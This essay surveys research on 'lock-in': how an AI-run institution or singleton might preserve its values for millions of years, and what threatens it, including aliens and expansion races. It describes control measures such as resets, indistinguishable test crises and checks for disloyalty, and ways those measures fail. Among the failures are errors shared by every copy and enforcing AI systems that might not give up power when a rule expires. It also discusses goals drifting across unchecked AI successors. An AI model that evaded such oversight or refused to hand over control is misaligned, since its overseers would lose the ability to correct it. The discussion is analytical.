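- It resets working systems to a well-tested state as often as their jobs allow. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies supervise the work and can veto it.
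- It tests systems in simulated crises that they can't tell from real ones, and examines their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.
- If some argument or dilemma repeatedly causes trouble, it chooses a safe but imperfect option and keeps its systems away from that subject in future.

The paper also favours a central source that interprets the institution's aims, so that other systems need only try to follow its interpretation. If distant parts of the institution each kept their own version of a complicated goal, the versions might diverge and lead to conflict. This is the paper's best answer to Palladium's claim that the specialised parts of a large order end up fighting one another, because the parts would have different jobs without having separate goals. A central interpreter is a single point of failure, though, so the paper suggests having several that settle their disagreements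 before anyone acts.

The weakest point is probably an error that every copy shares. Majority voting removes mistakes that differ from one copy to the next. But suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and someone devises a mistaken argument that convinces every copy that a permanent one-party state is the purest form of democracy. The copies would then vote for it unanimously. Resetting them wouldn't help, because the originals have the same weakness. A supervisor that hears only the conclusion might object, but it might also object to the conclusion of a sound argument. "AGI and Lock-In" admits that it can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift, although it reports finding no credible objection to total stability.

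*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which isn't a response to their paper, describes another possible difficulty. With any fixed amount of oversight, AI systems stay aligned only below a frontier. Above it, alignment decays unless institutions keep increasing their ability to steer. A civilisation that had stopped developing technology might stay below the frontier permanently, but a growing one might have to expand its supervision as long as it grew. Finnveden and colleagues would have AI systems do most of the supervising, so the expansion might be manageable.

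### Becoming permanent by degrees

An institution doesn't need all of this at the start. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

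Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. MacAskill gives the mathematics in a footnote. If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate, meaning the risk per unit of time that the government falls at time $t$ given that it has survived until then, its probability of surviving to time $t$ is

$$S(t)=e^{-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds}$$

The government has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral stays finite as $t$ grows without limit. Making each secure period twice as long as the last isn't enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 1% risk of falling in each period, however long the period is. It would have an 84% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to pass a million years, and a 69% chance of surviving the 37 needed to pass a trillion. With a 10% risk per period, those chances drop to 17% and 2%. In both cases the probability of survival approaches zero over time. But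 if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each new period, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. For the government to last forever, its leaders have to keep making each period safer than the last, even though it is twice as long.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He means effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. A forum reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls his arguments for the first two points surprisingly robust but finds no evidence for the third. Immortal rulers, for instance, would certainly shape the future, but they might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than mortals ever could. The reply questions whether anyone can tell in advance if the results of such stability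 would be good or bad, but it doesn't dispute that such stability is feasible.

### Disasters, rivals and aliens

Finnveden and colleagues treat natural disasters as a minor danger to such an institution. They cite an estimate that natural risks have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of ending humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. A civilisation of machines should do better. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because the dust blocks the sun and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, so an institution that wanted to last longer would have to move into space and keep its distant settlements loyal.

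Human rivals are a more serious threat. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. Foreigners can also destabilise a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The paper answers that a world government would have no foreigners. It argues that such a government is feasible if enough of the world wants one, and that a government with uncontested military and economic dominance could keep that dominance. The paper doesn't show that an institution with strong rivals could hold them off.

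If the institution has no defence against outsiders, the first claim still holds, since the founders could still store their values perfectly. The second also holds, because it covers faithful service only until "an external source" intervenes. The third fails, because a state with perfect loyalty at home could still lose a war next year, so no one could say how long the institution would last.

MacAskill accepts a similar limit in his essay. A single country could use AGI to entrench its own constitution, but this would last only if the country became dominant or could keep its share of world power, perhaps because defence was much easier than attack. Treaties that AGI systems enforced on both sides might also help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, likewise says that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time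 "without competition from other states".

Finnveden and colleagues make an explicit exception for aliens, who might already be stronger when the two civilisations met. Even on assumptions that favour alien life, they expect billions of years to pass before humanity's descendants first see another civilisation. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson estimates roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". He also doubts that one power could impose its values everywhere, unless a single AI improved itself so rapidly that it overtook everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this doubt by assuming that most of the world's powers agree, but such agreement may be no easier to achieve.

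For the first few million years, the institution would be safe from aliens even if it couldn't defeat them, because none are likely to arrive that soon. About 150 billion years from now, cosmic expansion will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach, and an institution that dominated its cluster of galaxies by then would never face outside interference again. To last a trillion years, though, it would have to survive the long period in between, when aliens could reach it.

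### What stability costs

Such an institution would prevent some changes that would correct mistakes. Succession, revolt and foreign influence have ended bad regimes as well as good ones. MacAskill makes a similar point about generations in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he attributes to the physicist Max Planck the view that science usually progresses because old scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it may stop in a society that designs its children to share its values. A dictator could also avoid ever hearing an opposing argument.

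The institution could still correct many factual mistakes. If a bridge collapsed, engineers could find out why and build a better one. The institution would find it much harder to discover that its aims were wrong, because its safeguards would treat such a discovery as a malfunction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less informed systems should veto the decisions of more informed ones, but note in a footnote that a summary that omits some crucial facts can easily make a good decision sound terrible. A supervisor strict enough to prevent all drift would therefore also reject real improvements.

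The paper warns that constant resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. It might be possible to design minds that these procedures wouldn't harm. But if the founders wrongly assumed that AI systems didn't matter, the institution might do them enormous harm for millions of years, because any system that began to object would look disloyal and be reset.

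An institution that feared drift in its values enough could go further and stop all work in philosophy, so that even an incoherent set of values might survive. It could also halt technological progress, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the sun destroyed the planet.

The authors allow that institutions that thought hard about ethics might all eventually behave in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could preserve a wide variety of values. The authors hope that this refusal would be uncommon.

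### Fixing only a few rules

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution might permanently protect some human rights, or ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, and leave other decisions to later generations. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion of locking in the minimisation of lock-in. This may require some permanent rules, because without them a future group could lock in something terrible.

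MacAskill takes a similar view in his book *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage that *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, he writes that if values will be locked in either way, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory ones. The review objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. This matters for an order with a few fixed rules, because individuals who refuse to go along with a policy are often the first to show that it is wrong. An order that watched everybody closely enough to prevent revolt might also discourage such refusals.

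In *Better Futures*, MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued for a similar limit, of 19 years, in a letter to James Madison. One precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years the members started negotiating permanent terms, which took effect four years later. MacAskill concedes that people might waste huge resources competing for influence at each renewal.

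An order of this kind would have to keep its few rules from multiplying. MacAskill himself warns in the path-dependence essay that a minimal set of moral norms could lead "inexorably" to much fuller lock-in. One way is through interpretation. A system meant to preserve democracy has to decide which parties, newspapers and school lessons endanger it, and after enough such decisions little might be left for people to decide. The founders could require the system to allow anything the rules didn't clearly forbid, but someone would still have to judge what the rules clearly forbade.

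It would also have to protect the process by which people change their minds. A government that could design its citizens could win free elections indefinitely by creating people who support it. A faction of uploads could copy itself until it had a majority, which would bring back the selection pressure that Bostrom wanted a singleton to control. So the rules would have to specify who may create new voters and what anyone may do to their beliefs, and these questions are difficult to settle permanently. If the founders got them wrong, nobody could correct the error, because this part of the order could not be revised.

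Expiry dates reduce this danger only if the institution gives up its power when they arrive. The AI systems that enforced the old rules would still control the army and the police on the day of the vote. Having resisted every earlier attempt to replace them, they would have to readily accept a decision to do so, and be able to tell a genuine vote from a rigged one.

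## A planetary singleton that meets another civilisation

A world government might control its own population completely, stay near its home star and never have met another civilisation. How long it can last depends partly on how likely another civilisation is to arrive, and estimates of that likelihood differ enormously.

### How likely a visit is

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which by definition expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can arise in a region that another already controls.

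The timing of new civilisations follows the *hard-steps* model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose life must complete $n$ steps, such as the origin of complex life, and each step would typically take much longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time $T$ is then proportional to $T^n$. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance.

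Humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. About 95% of stars outlast the sun, some by a factor of roughly two thousand, so most advanced life should appear on their planets long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain this early appearance by arguing that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that sees an empty sky has to appear before that happens.

The model needs three numbers to produce dates. The paper takes six as a middle value for $n$, based on the timing of events in Earth's history, and sets the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. It estimates their expansion speed from the fact that astronomers see no sign of them. Slow expanders would appear as huge patches in the sky, while fast ones would arrive soon after their own light, so anyone in a position to see them would usually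 have lost their planet already. Since astronomers see no such patches, the paper concludes that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with $n=6$ and expansion at half light speed, the middle half of the estimated meeting times falls between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now, and there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years.

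These figures assume that humanity's descendants also expand and meet the aliens halfway. If a singleton stayed on Earth, the meeting would take slightly more than twice as long, or about 1 to 4.7 billion years in the same scenario. For much of that range, the sun would make Earth uninhabitable for complex life before any aliens arrived.

A singleton that stays on its own planet counts as a quiet civilisation in this scheme, and it probably wouldn't meet another quiet one. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in the whole history of our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one. The visitor would therefore most likely belong to a civilisation that had been expanding for a very long time.

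All of this assumes that grabby aliens exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that there may well be nobody else. People usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. They tend to use a single best guess for each factor, and the paper gives a toy example of how this can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of each range gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations and practically no chance of having none. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low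 values make the product tiny.

The real factors are much less certain than this. For the rate at which life begins, Sandberg and colleagues use a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They find a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The failure to find anybody raises these probabilities to 53–99.6% and 39–85%, depending on which evidence one counts. The highest figures come from counting the evidence that nobody appears to have ever settled this part of the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues stress that the probabilities describe the state of human knowledge and are not a new measurement.

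That leaves a 15% to 61% chance that another civilisation exists in the observable universe, and the grabby estimates would apply, at most, in those cases. The comparison is rough because the Drake equation counts only civilisations that exist now, while a planetary order also faces a risk from ones that have yet to evolve.

Later work has weakened the case for the grabby model without making aliens less likely. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions behind hard steps by examining how life and the Earth's surface developed together. It suggests that evolution may produce human-like beings more predictably than Carter thought, though it doesn't claim to falsify his model. If it is right, humans may not be early, and the grabby model has no puzzle to explain. But civilisations would also be more common, so a planetary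 singleton might face more danger from them.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does without hard steps. In his model, self-spreading waves, for example of machines that copy themselves, start at a constant rate $\lambda$ per galaxy and travel at a fixed speed. The share of the universe they have filled is

$$f=1-e^{-\lambda K}$$

where $K$ stands for everything else, including the speed, the date when waves first became possible and the expansion of the universe. If they became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of light speed, roughly one wave for every million galaxies is enough to have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one for every billion galaxies is enough.

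Under the formula, a half-filled universe looks like a coincidence, because the rate that fills 90% of it is only about 22 times the rate that fills 10%. Someone who is uncertain about the rate by dozens of orders of magnitude should expect it to fall outside that narrow band. The universe would then be almost full or almost empty, and if it were full, humans probably wouldn't exist. Hanson and colleagues could reply that in their model most civilisations arise while the universe is filling up, largely regardless of the overall rate. But this works only if the birth rate of civilisations rises steeply over time, which again relies on the hard steps.

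*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines might spread without changing how the space they occupy looks. If so, the absence of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nobody is coming. Hanson and colleagues also accept that if alien regions look only subtly different, we can't infer how fast they expand from the lack of visible patches in the sky.

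If expansion is visible, a visit in the next few million years seems very unlikely. Over billions of years, the probability could be anywhere from negligible to above 50%, depending mostly on how often life begins.

### How much warning there would be

If an expanding civilisation sets out from a distance $D$ at speed $v$, its first light takes a time $D/c$ to arrive and the civilisation itself takes $D/v$. The warning is the difference between them:

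$$W=D\left(\frac{1}{v}-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

For a civilisation that starts 100 million light years away, this gives the following times.

| Speed of expansion | Journey | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 200 million years | 100 million years |
| 90% | 111 million years | 11 million years |
| 99% | 101 million years | 1 million years |
| 99.9% | 100.1 million years | 100,000 years |

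The formula ignores the expansion of space, which makes little difference at this distance but a large one over billions of light years.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, likewise expect very little warning of a wave travelling near light speed, but think people might see one travelling at 90% of light speed long before it arrived. They give several reasons why a wave might be slower, such as the energy it would need, damage from interstellar gas, and the time probes take to stop and copy themselves.

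The order also has to notice the light, and astronomers in another galaxy might not see anything odd until the aliens had spread a distance $r$ from their first star. The warning time is then $(D-r)(1/v-1/c)$, as if the expansion had begun at the nearer point. If nobody notices until the aliens have come halfway, the order loses half its warning time.

Weapons could travel faster than the civilisation that sends them. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a calculation that a 1,000-kilogram projectile at 99% of light speed would have an explosive power of 130 gigatonnes, about 20 times that of all the world's nuclear weapons. If a civilisation expanding at half light speed fired one as it set out, the planet in the example, 100 million light years away, would have 1 million years' warning instead of 100 million. Aiming at a planet from that distance may be impossible, but the aliens could fire from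 closer.

Speed greatly affects all these figures, and estimates of it depend on disputed reasoning. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), for instance, estimates the maximum practical speed using the Self-Indication Assumption, which says that one's own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. Bostrom notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that other theories of how to reason from one's own existence reject this assumption.

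Even 1 million years is about 200 times as long as writing has existed, so the singleton would probably have time to prepare.

### Arming against a stronger visitor

The order's chances would depend heavily on whether it had superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. It might have banned superintelligence to keep itself stable, because even a stagnant civilisation could last for millions of years if left alone, according to Finnveden and colleagues.

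Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that aliens or their machines would probably overpower a civilisation that permanently gave up superintelligence. He argues that people can hold only a handful of ideas in mind at once and couldn't compete with minds that attend to millions. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, a 30% chance that AI its alien makers failed to control takes over, and a 20% chance that humanity keeps its own region of space. He describes such numbers as rough, unstable guesses.

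His 80% is hard to reconcile with the results of Sandberg and colleagues, which give at most a 61% chance that anyone else exists in the observable universe. He could reply that more civilisations will evolve later. The conditional claim is easier to accept. If a civilisation that can travel between galaxies does arrive, a planet that has stopped at human intelligence has little chance of resisting it.

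So the order has a reason to build superintelligent systems and to keep improving them. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, reports a suggestion by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that this could cost the order its own goals, even if a single AI already ran the whole planet. He gives it only a sentence, but the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The AI expects that it may one day meet rivals from other stars, and it can't tell how strong they will be.
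2. It could become stronger by building a successor more capable than itself.
3. Verifying that the successor shares all its goals would take a long time, and might be beyond it, because the successor is the more capable of the two.
4. If it waits, rivals may get ahead, so it hands over power to a successor that it hasn't fully checked.

The successor then faces the same choice. If each handover has a 1% chance of changing the order's goals, those goals have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 handovers. The order could lose everything it was meant to preserve before any aliens appeared, or even if none ever did. Here, expecting an enemy is enough to create an internal threat, whereas Palladium's essay claimed that an outside enemy holds a large order together.

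The pressure to hurry depends on how soon contact might come. The grabby scenario gives a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, spending an extra thousand years checking a successor adds only about one chance in two million of meeting aliens unprepared. A patient singleton should accept that risk. It would have much more reason to rush if it had already seen an expansion wave approaching at 99% of light speed, or if it were competing for unclaimed space.

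The series of successors might also end. Soares expects any two spacefaring civilisations to have reached the same maximum level of technology by the time they meet. An order that reached that level early could stop building successors and check the last one as carefully as it liked. But Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a civilisation could never be certain it had the final theory of physics, because that belief is a scientific claim that might be wrong. It would therefore always have some reason to look for another improvement.

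### Hiding

An order that can't risk an arms race might try to stay hidden. Lane supports this with the "dark forest", an idea from the science fiction writer Liu Cixin. Each civilisation is like an armed hunter in the dark who can't tell whether the others are dangerous, and so keeps quiet and shoots anyone he finds. Lane argues that if just one civilisation reasons this way, the galaxy becomes a dark forest for all the others. Even a peaceful neighbour would be a danger, because it might broadcast the order's location to a hostile civilisation.

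Complete internal control would help a singleton hide, since one dissident with a powerful transmitter could reveal the planet. But it may be too late to hide. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for at least hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has attacked. They admit that this argument ignores survivorship bias, since a successful attack would have left no one to discuss it. An enemy might also be waiting for signs of industry, such as radio waves, which have travelled only about a hundred light years so far.

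Hiding wouldn't protect a planetary singleton from a grabby civilisation, which takes every star in its path and would reach the planet whether or not it knew that anyone lived there. Lane doubts that advanced civilisations would colonise widely, because they could get the materials they need more easily at home. Even if this is true of nearly all of them, the few exceptions could end up with most of the universe.

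### Bargaining

According to Tomasik, two civilisations can generally gain from trade if each cares less about extra control the more it already has. Humans seem to be like this. Bostrom observes that people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. An order that only wanted its own star would be very easy to satisfy, and a civilisation with millions of galaxies might leave it alone in return for something small.

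A planetary singleton might be able to trade with the other civilisation. Lane argues that goods cost more to carry between stars than to make at home, while information is cheap to send. The planet's best exports could therefore be its science, history and art. But it could sell each item to a given buyer only once, and a strong enough visitor could take them without paying.

Soares also expects advanced civilisations to trade instead of fighting, mainly because neither could easily destroy the other. He guesses that many aliens would trade grudgingly with humans but kill them if humans were the weaker side. A planet without superintelligence would be weaker, so it could not rely on bargaining to protect itself.

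Negotiation could go wrong. In tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move, which often leads competitors to cooperate. Lane warns that it breaks down when neither side can tell what the other's actions mean, because one misunderstanding can start an endless series of reprisals. Tit-for-tat also requires repeated communication, which would reveal the singleton's location. Misunderstandings would be slow to clear up, since a question to a civilisation 1,000 light years away would get no answer for 2,000 years.

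### Joining a wider order

The two sides would have less to negotiate if they already accepted the same rules. Bostrom calls the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale the "cosmic host". It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the makers of a simulation in which humanity lives. He suggests that such a host may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Convention.

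Civilisations might come to share values as they advanced, or work out rules by dealing with one another. They might also coordinate without contact, if each predicted what the others would do and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. An expanding civilisation might then spare a weak planet, even one with no weapons, because stronger powers it had yet to meet would treat it according to how it behaved.

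Bostrom recommends that any superintelligence humanity builds be a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates broadly, respects the host's norms and doesn't push its own interests too hard. He gives moral as well as prudential reasons. For example, a guest has reason to follow the rules of the house even if they seem odd. And if there are moral truths to discover, the host's members are more likely than humans to know them.

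Nobody knows what these norms are, or whether there are any. Bostrom allows that the host's members might be in conflict or have nothing to do with one another. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on assumptions that need better support, including that aliens are rational and expansionist and that advanced minds of different origins come to think alike.

Even if norms exist, they might not protect a small planet. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh interests, such as one vote for each civilisation or one for each joule of free energy. Under the energy rule, a singleton with one star would have about one vote for every ten trillion held by a civilisation with 100,000 galaxies of 100 million stars each.

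The host might also disapprove of an order that had banned superintelligence. Bostrom thinks the host may want humanity to build one, because a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out the norms and acting on them. He tentatively concludes that the host would dislike any delay that greatly increased the chance of superintelligence never being built. It might not mind a short pause to make the system safer.

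Obeying the host's norms could also defeat the purpose of a planetary singleton's internal controls, which exist to keep its aims from changing. In Bostrom's account, the host decides how hard a civilisation may push for its own goals, whatever that civilisation's moral views. A planetary government that agreed to this might keep its territory and its people, but it would have to give up any aims that the host didn't permit. It would also become part of a larger agency, so on the strict definition it would no longer be a singleton.

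## A singleton that must hold territory against faster expanders

A singleton that expands beyond its home planet may find others expanding at the same time, either aliens or colonies of its own species that it failed to keep. Suppose that it controls its own members completely, holds a few hundred stars and has good defences, while its neighbours expand as fast as they can. It has to keep its stars, and it may also want some of the unclaimed ones before its neighbours take them all. This competition resembles selection among powers on one planet, except that most of the territory is still unclaimed.

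### Why the frontier rewards speed

In the best-known model of such a race, from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), ships called "seeds" settle stars and other useful places, called "oases". A seed grows into a colony, which builds more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

Each colony has to choose between speed and saving. If it stays longer before launching, it can afford more seeds, but others get ahead of it. If its seeds fly further, they make fewer stops, but more of them die on the way. The fastest speed that a frontier can sustain is

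$$w=\max\frac{x}{s+x/v}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)}\ge 1$$

where $x$ is the distance flown, $v$ the speed of the seeds, $s$ the time a colony grows before launching, $R(s)$ what it can then spend on seeds, $C$ the cost of a seed, and $A(x)$ the number that have to set out for one to survive. The condition means that each colony must have at least one successor on average.

Hanson shows that at a stable frontier each colony has exactly one successor at the front. If colonists there could increase their numbers, some could use the surplus to leave sooner or fly further, and their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's.

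Colonies can expand faster by sending seeds farther, even if fewer survive the trip. Suppose a colony takes 100 years to build a million seeds, which fly at half the speed of light, and nine-tenths of the remaining seeds are lost every 10 light years. If the colony aims 30 light years away, 1,000 seeds arrive. Each generation takes 160 years, so the descendants advance at 19% of light speed. If it aims 60 light years away, only one seed arrives and each generation takes 220 years, but the descendants advance at 27% of light speed. After 10,000 years, the descendants making shorter trips have travelled about 1,900 light years, and those making longer trips about 2,700.

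Even frontier colonists save for a while, but only so that they can go faster later. When the risk per light year is constant, they do best to stay until their colony's growth starts to slow. They also devote a lot of resources to protection, since a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

Colonists who fall behind the frontier will eventually occupy most of the settled volume. Hanson expects them to keep their ancestors' preferences, and so to hurry to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations. He compares the colonisation wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The wave would use up whatever supports rapid growth, but might leave most of a star's light and mass, which could take too long to exploit.

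This leaves more for a patient singleton than the paper's title suggests, because it could follow the first wave and use the trunks. The paper allows for such slower waves but doesn't model them. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. The singleton would also need the colonists who stayed behind to let it in, and the model ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend.

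Hanson's result requires that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to work. A singleton removes the first two conditions only inside its borders. In March 1998 Hanson discussed this by email with the computer engineer Wei Dai. Hanson thought coordinated regions would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai asked whether the pressure would then apply only at the borders and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for very long, but said it would take a model to find out.

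A singleton also can't easily police the frontier from behind. In an earlier message in the exchange, Hanson pointed out that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Ten years later, he wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) that the mix of personalities among humanity's descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a "crucial era", but a singleton with fast neighbours has coordinated only its own part of the frontier.

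### Racing first and using the stars later

In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman replied to the worry about burnt commons. He imagines two civilisations that start close together, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty region of space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race at nearly full speed to the furthest galaxies within reach and only then start producing welfare.

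His arithmetic starts from what a self-copying probe has to carry. It needs an AI, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data in all. An instruction to create good lives later, or to obey orders that will arrive from behind the frontier, might add one part in a billion to that data. The engines, factories and shielding could outweigh the data storage by orders of magnitude. So the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth:

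$$10^{10}\text{ light years}\times 10^{-12}=0.01\text{ light years}$$

When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians have travelled 9,999,999,999.99, a gap that light crosses in less than four days. Shulman expects random differences in the spacing of stars, or in how many probes are hit by meteorites, to matter far more than this gap. If the two sides split the accessible universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians had all of it.

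The Eudaimonians would still have to burn some resources. If taking apart a solar system noticeably sped up the frontier, they would do it too, because the gain in territory would outweigh the loss. But as the universe filled up, fewer new colonies would be left to win, so they could burn less, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases they reached.

The reply fails if reachable space is unlimited. After a trillion trillion light years, a penalty of one trillionth would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before then. Shulman answers that cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away too quickly for anyone to travel that far.

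It also fails if good aims slow expansion much more than he estimates. Suppose the two civilisations begin 10 light years apart. With a speed penalty of a billionth, the Eudaimonians would lose 10 light years over the whole race, about the same as the original gap. With a penalty of a thousandth, they would lose 10 million light years, and their rivals could get to a great many galaxies first. So his conclusion could hold even if the penalty were hundreds of times larger than a trillionth, but not if caring about the future slowed probes by a noticeable percentage.

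In the comments under Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient competitors could keep a large share of whatever remained unburned if they controlled a large share of the frontier at the start, but he thought doing so would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. Error correction should keep the program intact, for much the same reasons Finnveden and colleagues gave for an institution on Earth.

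Another commenter objected that the Eudaimonians would have to be able to defend the stars they took, or all their resources might go on attack and defence. Shulman granted that the need for defence could interfere with long-term plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years to do more computing at lower temperatures. The owners could at least use everything up quickly, but that might be a huge sacrifice. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of $10^{30}$. If he is right, an insecure singleton could lose nearly all the value of its resources even if it captured half the universe.

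### How much speed costs

Sandberg also works out how much a race would burn. Suppose a civilisation turns a fraction $f$ of its available mass into probes and converts all the rest into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

$$v=c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

If half the available mass goes into probes and the rest is converted into energy to launch them, the probes travel at 87% of light speed. If a tenth goes into probes, they travel at 99.5%, and if a hundredth does, at 99.995%. Over a billion light years (ignoring cosmic expansion), going from 87% to 99.5% saves about 150 million years. Going from 99.5% to 99.995% saves only about 5 million more, and requires ten times as much mass per kilogram of probe. Dust and radiation eventually limit the probes' speed, however much energy is used.

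Settling space would use few resources compared with those it would gain. Sandberg estimates that the mass and energy of a single solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of light speed. He therefore doubts that settlement on the largest scale would waste significant resources.

Saving resources can even win the race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes at 83% of light speed to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group can manage only 55% of light speed and would arrive after 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40, after which the other group's lead is too great. The first group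 could have done the same, and Sandberg calls not doing so a major strategic mistake.

Sandberg and Hanson reach very different conclusions mainly because they assume different kinds of journey. Hanson's colonists make many hops, so small advantages compound over many generations. Sandberg's probes can cross between galaxies with few stops, so selection has much less opportunity to act. Nobody knows which kind of journey is practical.

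Sandberg mentions two cases in which a race could use up any amount of resources. In one, so many probes are lost that the civilisation must send enormous numbers. In the other, rivals have all reached the speed limit and keep launching more probes as "lottery tickets". He also warns that groups could waste a great deal if they lost contact before agreeing on good rules.

### Rivals that won't bargain

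The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Like Bostrom, he worries that intense competition may gradually eliminate them all.

Carlsmith separates this from several easier problems. He thinks human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but human values still might, because AI systems could work on people's behalf, just as a security guard can protect children who aren't his own. The alignment problem could also put people with good aims at a disadvantage. He supposes that someone has solved it and asks what could still go wrong.

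One possibility is a race that leaves everybody worse off than some available alternative, like an arms race or the burning of the commons. The remedy is an agreement, which may be hard to reach but which every party wants. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

The hardest version of the problem remains even without this kind of waste, and it concerns the *strategy-stealing assumption*, roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. For instance, someone who wants happiness and a machine that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Shulman's Eudaimonians rely on this assumption. Carlsmith suggests that it could fail against rivals with "locust-like" values, who want resources only for faster growth. Such a rival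 might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even the paperclip machine wouldn't do that, because it would end up with fewer paperclips.

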